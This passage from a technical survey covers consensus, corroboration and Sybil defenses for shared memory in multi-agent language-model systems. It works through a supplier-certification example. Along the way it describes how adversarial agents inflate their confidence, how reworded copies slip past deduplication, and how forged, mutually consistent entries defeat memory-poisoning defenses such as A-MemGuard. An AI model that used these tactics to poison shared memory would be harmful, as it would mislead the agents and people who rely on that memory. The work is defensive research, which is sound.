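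Numbers are easier because any value within the range of honest reports is often good enough. Constantinescu and colleagues study a general form of this requirement. For a single number, they find that n > 2f is enough if messages arrive on time and the agents use signatures, and n > 3f is enough otherwise. These thresholds don't depend on how many different numbers are possible. Suppose six agents report delivery times of 12, 12, 13, 14, 14 and 15 days, and agent 3 reports 2. The median of the seven reports is 13. As long as no more than three of the seven agents are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, although a corrupted agent can still move it within that range.

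The agents can also be allowed to leave a question undecided. Duvignau, Raynal and Schiller (2021), in *Self-stabilizing Byzantine- and Intrusion-tolerant Consensus*, build on an algorithm by Mostéfaoui and Raynal that never decides a value proposed only by corrupted agents, and returns an error symbol if it can't decide. It requires n > 3f, whatever the number of possible values. With seven agents and f = 2, it works roughly as follows:

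1. Each agent sends its value to the others by reliable broadcast.
2. It waits for values from five agents, then announces whether its own value appears at least three times among them.
3. The others check this announcement against the values they have received. If the value lacks support, they replace it with the error symbol.
4. The agents hold a yes/no consensus on whether exactly one supported value remains. If so, they decide it, and otherwise they return the error symbol.

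If at most two agents are corrupted (f = 2), three matching copies from different agents (f + 1) must include at least one from an uncorrupted agent. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Multivalued Consensus* (2023) uses the same count to prove that a value backed only by corrupted agents can never be chosen.

The corroboration rule avoids the camp argument in the same way, because it can leave a claim unconfirmed. If the uncorrupted observers are all correct, they give the same answer and form one camp of at least f + 1, so the rule reaches a result, but it may not if they disagree. Goren and colleagues object that a protocol that returns a default value is useless for a blockchain, which has to make progress at every step. For the supplier file, though, "unconfirmed" is a useful answer as long as an agent or an employee then investigates.

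### Do language-model agents reach agreement?

All these results assume that uncorrupted agents follow the protocol exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested what happens when language models have to work out an agreement by themselves. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent showed the others a proposed number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The outcome counted as valid consensus only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another.

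With no adversary present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. A warning in the prompt about possible malicious agents reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time it took to agree, even though no malicious agents were present. A team that warns its agents about false entries might see similar effects if the agents also have to negotiate.

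The researchers then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. Success fell further, mostly because the agents ran out of time, which is a failure of liveness. They rarely settled on an invalid number, even though the camp argument rules out any guarantee that nine agents choosing among 51 numbers will avoid the adversary's number.

The stopping rule probably made this easier for the adversaries in the largest groups. A group of eight honest agents and four adversaries needed eight votes to stop, so if the adversaries refused, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

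These rates may not hold for other systems. Berdoz and colleagues tested two small models from one family, with 25 runs per setting and a single attack strategy. Stronger models might do much better, but the adversaries in these tests were fairly weak, since they could not send different messages to different agents or block other agents' messages.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Other researchers have tried using the models' own judgement of which answers are good. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, presented at the AI conference AAAI, 2026) reports that its method, CP-WBFT, works even when six of seven agents are malicious. That would far exceed the classical limit, which requires fewer than one third of agents to be malicious.

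In this method, each agent gives an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. In one example, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each, one agent answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, and the group correctly chooses 6.

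The confidence can come from asking the model for it or from training a small classifier to estimate it from the model's internal activations. With the classifier, and with every agent connected to every other, all the agents ended with the right answer in both the maths test and the safety test. When the models stated their own confidence, the group was right on 90% of the maths questions and 30% of the safety questions.

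The "malicious" agents in these tests were only weaker models that tried to answer correctly. Each test used ten questions that the researchers picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. This gap was unreliable. In the maths test with stated confidence, 70% of all the agents' answers were right before they exchanged anything. Only one of the seven agents was honest, so the six malicious ones must have been right about two thirds of the time.

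A real attacker would lie about its confidence. Because the method averages confidence, one agent that reports 1.0 for a false answer beats six honest agents that report 0.9 for the true one. So with stated confidence, the method can't tolerate even one attacker in the worst case. The classifier would be harder to fool, but it needs access to the internals of every model, which an operator has only if it runs them all itself.

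### Letting the reader do the scoring

Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT against an adversary that always claims a confidence of 1.0. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In their method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores how reliable the neighbours claim to be. A fixed rule then discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below the agent's own. The agent revises its answer using the rest, and the cycle repeats.

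The method's guarantee depends on which agents can talk to each other. Each agent may have at most F corrupted neighbours, and the network must be "(F + 1)-robust". This means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. This condition prevents the filtering from cutting the network into isolated parts. A network of seven agents, each connected to all the others, meets it for F = 3.

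Lee and colleagues also prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. They state this for all agents, but it seems to hold only for reliable ones. The filter never removes an answer that scores above the agent's own, so an agent with a very poor answer may keep other poor ones. The scores are each agent's own judgements, and the proof doesn't show that they are correct.

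Four of the seven agents always ran on the stronger model. The other three were one adversary and two weaker models, except on HMMT-25, where all three were adversaries. The table gives the results for fully connected groups. A majority counts as right when most of the honest agents give the correct answer.

| Test | Stronger model | Strong agents' accuracy before and after Self-Anchored Consensus | Honest majority right, Self-Anchored Consensus | Honest majority right, CP-WBFT |
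|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 78% | 78% | 49% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 83% → 82% | 83% | 17% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 72% | 75% | 47% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% → 67% | 77% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 93% | 93% | 10% |

Scoring by the reader clearly works better than trusting the sender, but the strong agents improved on only one of the five tests. On HMMT-25, a set of competition problems, all four strong agents answered every problem correctly before the exchange. A majority vote among the seven agents would therefore have scored 100%, but the exchange reduced this to 93%.

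The adversary also only replayed a weaker model's answers and did not write wrong solutions designed to convince the scorers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this behaviour, in groups of seven or nine, and that the method needs agents that can recognise a correct answer. Reasoning alone can't settle a supplier's status, so for the supplier file, scoring by the reader could not replace additional observers.

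### Leaving the counting to ordinary code

These experiments suggest that models should observe and fixed code should count. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, a short program that collected the starting numbers and picked the lowest would have reached valid consensus in all 600 runs without an adversary. With an adversary, it would still finish on time, but it could pick the adversary's number.

With an append-only log, readers can agree on a result without negotiating. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (Georgiou, Piduguralla and Peri, 2025) describes a consensus algorithm for graphics processors in which each process tries to add its value to a list that nobody can overwrite. Every process then reads the same number of entries from the start of the list and takes the most common value, with a fixed rule for ties. They all get the same result because they apply the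 same function to the same data. For the supplier file, the function would instead return an answer only if f + 1 different writers support it, and "unconfirmed" otherwise.

Counting confirmations in code also takes fewer model calls. With n agents and T rounds, Self-Anchored Consensus takes n(1 + 2T) model calls, or 91 for seven agents and the six rounds used in the experiments. The corroboration rule needs three agents to look up the certificate, and the counting needs no model.

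The main objection is that code can't understand text. A language model or a person still has to decide that "certification never granted" means "no" in the certificate field. It is safest for each observer to fill in the form itself before signing it. If one model converted everyone's notes, its mistakes would affect every report, and three confirmations would depend on one agent. Code also gives a careless observation the same weight as a careful one. Where readers can check an answer, as in mathematics, a model's judgement adds information that counting can't.

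The software around the model should count the confirmations. If the prompt told the model to believe only claims with two confirmations, the model would have to count them itself, and it might miscount or abandon the rule after reading a persuasive entry. Instead, when agent 5 sends its query, the memory can count the reports and return the result with the entries: one observer (agent 3) reports that the supplier is certified, two (agents 2 and 4) report that it isn't, and the confirmed answer is "not certified".

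## When confirmations are not independent

Agent 5 accepted "not certified" because agents 2 and 4 both reported it and the company expected at most one corrupted writer. Agent 4's report adds evidence only if it could have differed from agent 2's. Perhaps both agents run on the same model and misread the register in the same way, a common-mode error. Or perhaps agent 4 never opened the register and only restated what agent 2 wrote, so the file holds one observation signed by two agents.

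These problems need different remedies. A record of where each entry came from would expose the restatement, but it would not help with two agents that each read the register and made the same mistake.

### An honest majority for a false claim

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies agents that make the same mistakes. In its setup, a committee votes on a proposed change, such as giving a program write access to a company's live systems. Every member receives the same evidence and returns a signed vote to endorse, reject or abstain. The change goes through once q members have endorsed it. A committee could use the same procedure to decide whether to admit an entry to a shared memory.

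A member commits an *epistemic fault* when it follows the voting procedure but gets the question wrong. It signs with its own key, answers in time and never signs two conflicting votes, so its conduct looks the same as that of a member that judged correctly. "Honest" in the paper's title means only that a member follows the procedure. If many members endorse the same false claim, the fault is *coherent* and can put that claim into the memory. If members make different errors, the fault is *dispersive* and mainly keeps true claims out.

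He and Yu prove that no rule based only on who voted and how they voted can guarantee that accepted claims are true. Any useful rule accepts some record of votes, such as seven signed endorsements of "the supplier is certified". The seven members could have produced this record by reading the evidence correctly or by all making the same mistake. The signatures and votes are identical in both cases, so the rule accepts the claim either way. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because even a unanimous vote could be a shared mistake. The camp argument against strong consensus has a similar structure but relies on corrupted agents, which this proof doesn't require.

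The operator needs something besides votes to rule out the second situation. He and Yu list a fixed test of the claim, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, and a limit on how many members endorse the same false claim. Only the limit lets the operator rely on voting without checking the claim itself.

When all members run the same model, adding members cannot bring the error rate below the rate of the errors they share. Suppose 5% of certificates have a layout that the model misreads. All the members then endorse the same false claim in at least 5% of cases, whether there are five members or five hundred. In the earlier example with one corrupted agent and honest observers who each err 5% of the time, adding observers helped only because their errors were independent. If the honest observers always err together, the chance of a false confirmation is 5% with three, five or seven observers.

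### Choosing a threshold for ten agents

The corroboration rule counted attackers and mistaken agents together in f. He and Yu count them separately, because a mistaken agent that follows the procedure does less damage than an attacker. For a committee of n members, let

- a be the largest number of members that may break the procedure in any way;
- e be the largest number of other members that may endorse the same false claim;
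- u be the largest number of other members that may fail to endorse a true claim, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late.

The threshold q then has to meet three conditions:

- **Truth:** q > a + e, so that the attackers and the mistaken members together can't get a false claim accepted.
- **Agreement:** q > (n + a)/2, so that two conflicting claims can't both be accepted, by the same overlap argument as for replicas.
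- **Liveness:** q ≤ n − a − u, so that a true claim can be accepted even if every attacker stays silent.

The truth condition is the f + 1 rule with f = a + e. The agreement condition doesn't contain e because mistaken members never sign two conflicting votes.

Take a committee of ten with one possible attacker (a = 1) and two members that may fail to endorse a true claim (u = 2). Agreement requires more than 5.5 votes, so at least 6, and liveness allows at most 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. Whether any threshold works then depends on e:

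| Members that may share an error (e) | Votes required for truth | Votes required for agreement | Most votes liveness allows | Thresholds that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | None |
| 9 | 11 | 6 | 7 | None |

The last row describes a committee in which all nine other members run on the same model and can err together. It would need eleven votes but has only ten members. With e = 3 the committee works, although an operator who treated the three mistaken members as attackers throughout would need 3(a + e) + 1 = 13 members.

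The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates of e and u. In He and Yu's model, each of these limits may fail with a small probability that the operator chooses. If each probability is 5%, both limits hold at least 90% of the time. To estimate e, the operator would give the committee false claims with known answers and record how many members endorse each one. He and Yu propose this procedure but have not carried it out, and the numbers in their seven-member example are invented. They warn that a few hundred test cases can't support a claim of one failure in a million. They also want the estimate to expire after a set period, typically 30 days, and whenever a provider changes a model.

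An attacker can also look for cases where the committee does worse than it did in testing. The supplier file is vulnerable to this because the unsafe supplier writes some of the documents the agents read, and can try different wordings until it finds one that several models misread.

The operator can't find e from the correlations between pairs of members alone. Suppose three agents each err half the time, and any two of them err together a quarter of the time, as independent agents would. All three could still err together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent. The operator therefore has to measure how often large groups err at once.

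### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority result. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

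*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded to supporters of the method that the experiment had examined only one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. The result shows that an engineer can't calculate the benefit of using several versions by multiplying their individual failure rates. It doesn't show that several versions are no better than one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, they lack even the separate authors that the versions in the experiment had.

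Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in nine language models from seven companies. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, φ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models always err together. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k models are worth:

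effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

As k increases, the result approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A rule requiring all nine votes would therefore have accepted 29 false answers, and any lower threshold would have accepted at least as many.

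Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 between companies and about 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Weighting votes by each model's past accuracy, or estimating the error patterns statistically, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

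Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of them. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.0 votes on a different test that had fixed correct answers. That test asked for the better of two responses, and the models' majority was right 93% of the time. On the sentence tasks, ten people were worth roughly 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Newer models may have different correlations, and looking up a supplier in a register is an easier task with other sources of error. An operator therefore shouldn't apply the two-vote figure to the supplier file, but shouldn't assume seven votes either.

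*Semantic Quorum Assurance* reports a much better result. A panel of different models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, approved 0.3% of unsafe changes to computer systems, compared with 18.5% for a single agent. The test left out ambiguous cases, and the panel also used vetoes and weighted votes, so the variety of models may explain only part of the improvement. For agents that share a model family, the paper sensibly suggests assuming that their errors may be fully correlated until tests show otherwise.

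### A benchmark for repeated claims

The other failure of independence occurs when several agents pass on the same source. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to study this failure. Its main part runs a team of six agents for six rounds. In each round, some agents receive short documents, and each can see the entries already in the shared memory. The agents propose one-sentence claims and are told to name the documents and entries that each claim relies on. An admission policy then admits the claim, requests more evidence, keeps the claim private or abstains. Only admitted claims enter the shared memory. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only that memory.

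All the scenarios are fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true and which documents are copies. In one scenario, two agents receive different names for the new head of a county board, and two rounds later another agent receives a register document that confirms one of the names. The researchers ran 100 set-ups like this with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, one model played all six agents and the reader.

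The table shows the reader's results under eight policies. The ranges cover the four models, and the last column includes only scenarios with a true answer to find.

| Policy | When it admits a claim | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | Never | 0% | 0% |
| Share all | Always | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
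| Model as judge | The language model approves it | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Source-type rule | A recent source labelled authoritative supports it, without contradiction | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Independence vote | Two sources support it after the policy merges near-identical texts | 11–18% | 17% |
| DEPEN | Enough support remains after it discounts suspected copiers | 11–18% | 15–17% |
| Review all correlated | Its support doesn't look correlated; otherwise it goes to review | 11–18% | 13–17% |

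Admission matters so much because the reader accepted almost anything in the memory. When the memory held one false entry on the question and no true one, the reader repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. The prompt encouraged this by describing the entries as vetted and instructing the reader to use nothing else. The result therefore applies to an agent with no other source and no reason for doubt. Agents that can check other sources may do better.

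A true entry beside the false one helped considerably. The reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and named both answers in another 29%. With three or more false entries against one true entry, it gave only the false answer in 42% of tests, but there were only 24 such tests. All the tests with a single false entry beside a true one came from scenarios in which an authoritative document eventually confirmed the truth, so a true entry may offer less protection in other scenarios.

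### Why removing duplicates also removed true claims

The independence vote admitted 12% to 31% of the false claims submitted to it, but only 5% to 13% of the true ones. It requires two sources, and a true claim often has only one. If the second source is a copy of the first, merging them leaves a single source, whether the claim is true or false. In the 60 basic runs for each model, the independence vote, DEPEN and the review policy admitted nothing.

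The benchmark's design probably made this worse. The policies judged each claim only by the documents it cited. In some scenarios, a second agent held independent confirmation, but if each agent cited only its own document, neither claim had two sources. A memory that collects all reports on one question before counting them, like the form with fixed fields described earlier, would keep this confirmation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show merging rejects copies but don't show that it accepts genuine corroboration.

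Another part of the benchmark also suggests that the policies don't use all the information available to them. It consists of fixed cases built from public fact-checking data and similar sources, and a policy scores a point when it takes the action that the researchers' own rule prescribes. Two simple classifiers, trained on earlier cases and given all the evidence in a case at once, scored about 65% on the 400 test cases, while the best hand-written rule scored 37%.

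### Rewording, false labels and perfect knowledge

Li and colleagues gave one agent two documents making the same claim, to separate the effect of a source's form from the effect of the claim's truth. The second document was a word-for-word copy of the first, a reworded copy or an independent source. The table shows how often each policy admitted the claim when it was false and when it was true. Each figure pools 20 to 40 runs, and some cover only Qwen and Claude.

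| Policy | Word-for-word copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent source: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 90% / 95% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Majority vote | 90% / 90% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 97% |
| Model as judge | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
| Source-type rule | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Independence vote | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
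| Comparison by meaning | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 95% / 95% |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

A good policy would have a low first number and a high second number in every cell. But the two numbers are usually close, because the policies respond mainly to the form of the second document.

The independence vote compares wording. A reworded copy falls below its similarity threshold, so the policy counts the copy as a second source and admits the claim. The supplier could exploit this by writing "we hold a valid certificate" in an email to agent 3 and "our certification is up to date" in a brochure for agent 6.

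Comparing meanings works better. In an additional test, a language model checked whether each of two texts implied the other, and the policy merged them if so. This reduced the admission rate for reworded false claims to 10%. But independent observers of the same fact also produce reports that agree in meaning. If agents 2 and 4 both report "not certified", their reports imply each other, so the policy would merge them and discard real confirmation. In the benchmark, the policy mostly kept independent sources separate, presumably because they didn't say quite the same thing.

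The source-type rule rejected reworded copies only because they were labelled as web documents. When Li and colleagues labelled the same false copies as register documents, the rule admitted them in 35 of 40 runs, and the reader gave the false answer in 70% of the 40 runs. The rule never checked whether a document was a copy or whether its label was correct. It did well overall because most scenarios included a correctly labelled register document that contained the true answer. In scenarios without one, readers never found the true answer under this rule.

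With perfect knowledge of which documents were copies, the independence vote admitted no copied falsehood, however it was worded. It also rejected every true claim whose second source was a copy, which is correct by its own standard because a copy adds no evidence for a true claim either. But knowing which documents were copies did not show whether the independent sources were accurate. When two of them made the same false claim, the vote admitted it in 95% of runs. He and Yu's proof concerns these cases, in which the supporting evidence looks the same whether the claim is true or false.

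### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

A real shared memory can sometimes infer which contributors copy from others, though not perfectly. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava published DEPEN, a method for combining data from sources that contradict one another. As Li and colleagues describe it, DEPEN uses statistical agreement between sources to estimate how accurate each one is and which ones copy, and gives suspected copiers less weight.

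Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose agents 3 and 6 each get 5% of certificate expiry dates wrong, and each certificate has ten equally likely wrong dates. If the agents work independently, the chance that both give the same wrong date is 0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or 1 in 4,000. If agent 6 copies agent 3, the chance is 5%, which is 200 times higher. Both give the right date 90% of the time if they are independent and 95% if agent 6 copies, so a shared right date is almost no evidence of copying. If the operator initially put the chance that agent 6 copies at 1%, one shared wrong date would raise it to 67%.

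Language models complicate this calculation because two agents running on the same model may give the same rare wrong date without copying. The statistics can't easily distinguish copying from an error caused by the shared model. The distinction matters little for counting votes, since the second report deserves less weight either way, but it would matter if the operator punished agent 6 for copying.

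The method also needs many claims by the same sources before shared mistakes stand out, and it won't catch a source that copies for the first time. The benchmark was a poor test of these statistics because its version of DEPEN compared wording in the same way as the independence vote. The two made identical decisions with three of the four models.

### A-MemGuard and Mem0

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, use agreement among memory entries to find poisoned ones. For each query, the system works as follows:

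1. It retrieves several related entries.
2. For each entry separately, the language model explains how the entry bears on the query, and the system reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations.
3. It scores how far each chain departs from the others and discards entries whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons" in a second memory. If the agent's next plan resembles one of them, the agent has to revise the plan.

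This can expose an entry that looks harmless alone but leads to an unusual action. Wei and colleagues report that their method reduced the success of attacks by more than 95%. But they assume that most stored entries are benign, and this assumption fails in two situations that matter for shared memories.

One arises when only one entry matches the query, as agent 3's might, because there is nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory formation, had to skip the check in this case when it adapted A-MemGuard. The other arises when false entries outnumber true ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats A-MemGuard by filling the store with forged entries that agree with one another, until they form the consensus. A false claim that several honest agents repeat could have the same effect. *MemLineage* points out that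 A-MemGuard doesn't record which entries an agent derived from which, so it has no direct way to discount the repeats.

Li and colleagues used A-MemGuard's consistency check as an admission policy, comparing each proposed claim with its cited sources and the five closest entries in memory. The check rejected none of the false claims with Qwen and Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. False claims got through mostly because they came with false documents that supported them. With Claude, the check also withheld about a third of the true claims. These results don't contradict A-MemGuard's original tests, because Li and colleagues used only one of its components, and at a different stage from the one it was designed for.

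Li and colleagues also replaced their store with Mem0, which merges new claims into existing entries when they overlap. Mem0 absorbed 5% to 86% of the admitted claims, depending on the model, but by the end it held a false entry in 50% to 62% of runs, almost the same as the original store. Most of what it removed repeated falsehoods it had already saved. Merging still prevents one claim from filling a reader's search results, but a merged entry that records "three agents agree" would be misleading unless it also recorded where the three agents got the claim.

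### How much agents repeat one another

Li and colleagues tested how much repetition comes from the memory itself by preventing the agents from reading it, while the final reader still could. Claude agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of their claims had resulted from reading the shared entries. The number of false entries in 60 runs hardly changed, falling from 28 to 27, because the falsehoods came from the documents. Reading the memory had only led the agents to make more claims.

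In this test, the memory admitted everything, so the extra statements couldn't influence admission. The test did not examine whether they would lead a policy that counts supporters to admit an entry. In the supplier file they could, because a program that only counts signatures would count each repeat of agent 3's entry as another supporter.

Checking the memory's log is a more reliable way to find out what agents relied on than asking them. The log shows which entries each agent retrieved before it wrote. It can't prove that agent 5 copied agent 3's entry, but it does show whether agent 5 had seen it. Agents don't always declare their sources. When the memory admitted everything, the Llama agents produced at least 666 claims that contained a false answer and named no document or shared entry. A corrupted agent could also lie about its sources.

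### Counting separate observations

The number to count, then, is how many separate observations support a claim, however many agents report them. Two reports are separate if no single lie or mistake would explain both. Malkhi and Reiter's fail-prone systems, described earlier for storage servers, provide a way to apply this. The operator lists sets of reports that could all be false for one reason, for example:

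- all reports that go back to the supplier's own statements;
- all reports from agents that read the same document with the same model;
- all reports from agents that one person or company controls, including any false identities.

The memory then confirms a claim only if no single one of these sets contains all the reports supporting it. To tolerate two such causes at once, it would require that no two sets together contain all those reports.

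Suppose agent 3 writes "certified" after reading the supplier's email, agent 5 repeats agent 3's entry, and agent 6 finds the same claim in the supplier's brochure. One lie by the supplier explains all three reports, so they count as one observation. Agents 2 and 4 both read the certifier's register and report "not certified". If they use the same model, one misreading could explain both reports, so they also count as one observation. If agent 7 then looks up the supplier's number in the register with an ordinary program and gets the same result, a misreading by the model can no longer explain all the reports, and the memory can confirm "not certified".

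An error in the register itself could still explain all three. Whether that error belongs on the list depends on how far the company trusts the certifier, which can't be determined by counting agents. The list can also be incomplete. Kohli's results suggest that "the same model" may be too narrow a category, since models from different companies made many of the same mistakes.

The operator can make more observations independent by having observers report before they see what the file contains on the question, so that they don't repeat one another. Observers can also use different sources, and at least one can use a method other than a language model. The software that fetches a document should record where the document came from, because the benchmark's source-type rule failed when it relied on a label that nobody had checked.

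Counting observations instead of agents leaves many more claims unconfirmed, since seven reports may contain only one observation. For important claims, a direct check may take less work than finding more observers. If the certifier signs its certificates digitally, a program can verify the signature, and one valid certificate is better evidence than reports from seven agents that have read the supplier's email.

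## One attacker with many identities

The counting rules so far rely on telling writers apart, but writers are identified in the memory only by names and keys. A valid signature doesn't show that two keys belong to different people. If anyone may register as a writer of the supplier file, the unsafe supplier can register twice and provide both confirmations the company requires.

Requiring ten confirmations doesn't help if an attacker can create ten identities for free. Rules based on a share of the writers fail too. Suppose an attacker adds s corrupted identities to a group of h honest agents. A protocol that requires n > 3f, where f of the n agents are corrupted, then needs h + s > 3s, or s < h/2. With six honest agents, three false identities are enough to violate this condition. If a decision needs more than two thirds of the registered writers, the same three identities can also block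 every decision by staying silent.

In a Sybil attack, a term Douceur (2002) introduced in *The Sybil Attack*, one attacker uses many identities. The paper examines whether strangers on a network can prove that they are different from one another.

### What strangers can prove about themselves

Douceur distinguishes between entities, which have their own computing resources, and identities, which are the names that entities present to others, such as the hash of a public key. The model makes defense easier by assuming that every message arrives within a known time and that nobody can forge a signature. However, participants know each other only through messages. To find out whether two identities belong to different entities, a participant can ask a trusted authority, run its own tests or rely on other participants. Douceur leaves out the authority and shows that the other two options achieve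 little.

A participant that tests identities itself has to set a task that one entity could not do alone. It could ask each identity to reply within a short time, store a large amount of unique data, or solve a puzzle. In Douceur's puzzle, the tester sends a random number y, and the identity must find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z together ends in a set number of binary zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the tester can check the answer with a single hash.

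The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore pass it about ρ times. If honest writers use small laptops and the attacker rents a machine 50 times as powerful, the attacker can get about 50 identities.

The tester must also test all identities at once. Otherwise, the attacker can solve a puzzle for one identity and then use the same machine for the next. With a puzzle that takes one minute, a single laptop could create 1,440 identities in a day. Storage tests avoid this problem if the tester keeps asking for parts of the stored data, but honest participants then have to give up most of their storage for as long as they take part.

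Letting members vouch for newcomers adds weaknesses. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker with q identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can exploit members that run their tests at different times. It divides the honest members into groups of q and presents a different identity to each group. With six honest members and q = 2, it gets three identities, each vouched for by two honest members.

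Douceur shows that if a system tolerates a fraction φ of corrupted identities, and each attacker can obtain g identities, the system tolerates only a fraction φ/g of corrupted entities. With g = 3, a limit of one third of identities becomes one ninth of entities.

Without an authority, participants need nearly equal resources, the whole system must test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of corrupted participants. Douceur proves that each condition is necessary. He also argues that no large distributed system can meet them, but this is a judgement about large open networks, not a proven result. A small group could perhaps meet the conditions, but it can usually just appoint an authority.

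Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage system that identifies each computer partly by its internet address, and therefore relies on the organisation that allocates addresses. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to internet addresses would have removed much of the system's protection against false identities.

### Certificates and prices

Certification is the most direct defence. It assumes that everyone trusts the certifying authority and that the authority can recognise a person or company that applies twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into eleven approaches and found that about half the papers either suggested certification or described the problem without offering a solution.

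Another option is to charge for each identity, in money or work. This works only if the false identities an attacker needs would cost more than the attacker could gain. Suppose a false certification is worth €10,000 to the unsafe supplier, and the file requires two confirmations. Each identity would have to cost more than €5,000 to make the attack unprofitable, and honest writers would have to pay the same price. If the operator doesn't remove the false identities after the first lie, the supplier can use them again at no extra cost.

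Simple obstacles give little protection against an attacker who creates many identities. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues note in *SybilLimit* that an attacker can get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, by reposting them on its own site for visitors to solve. It can also steal internet addresses from many different networks.

### Using trust between people

SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit, both by Yu and colleagues, try to limit false identities without an authority or a fee. They use a network in which each node is an identity and each link represents a real relationship of trust between two people. An attacker can create any number of nodes and link them to one another, but can link one to an honest person's node only by persuading that person to trust them. Yu and colleagues call the links between the attacker's nodes and honest nodes attack edges.

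In SybilGuard, each node sends a route through the network, and a verifier accepts another node if their routes cross and the node's key is registered at the crossing. Each node forwards routes by a fixed table, so all routes that arrive over the same link leave over the same link. Routes from false identities therefore merge once they cross the same attack edge, and then differ only in how many steps they have left. Each route can register only one key, so the number of false identities that get in over one attack edge is less than the length of a route.

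SybilLimit replaces the one long route with many short ones and compares the links on which they end. *SoK: The Evolution of Sybil Defense via Social Networks* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013) describes a simplified version in which two honest nodes each pick √m links at random from the m links in the honest network. They have about a 63% chance of picking at least one link in common, and larger samples make a match almost certain. A false identity rarely gets a match, because most of its routes never leave the attacker's part of the network.

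The table compares the limits for n honest nodes. The numbers come from an artificial network of a million nodes.

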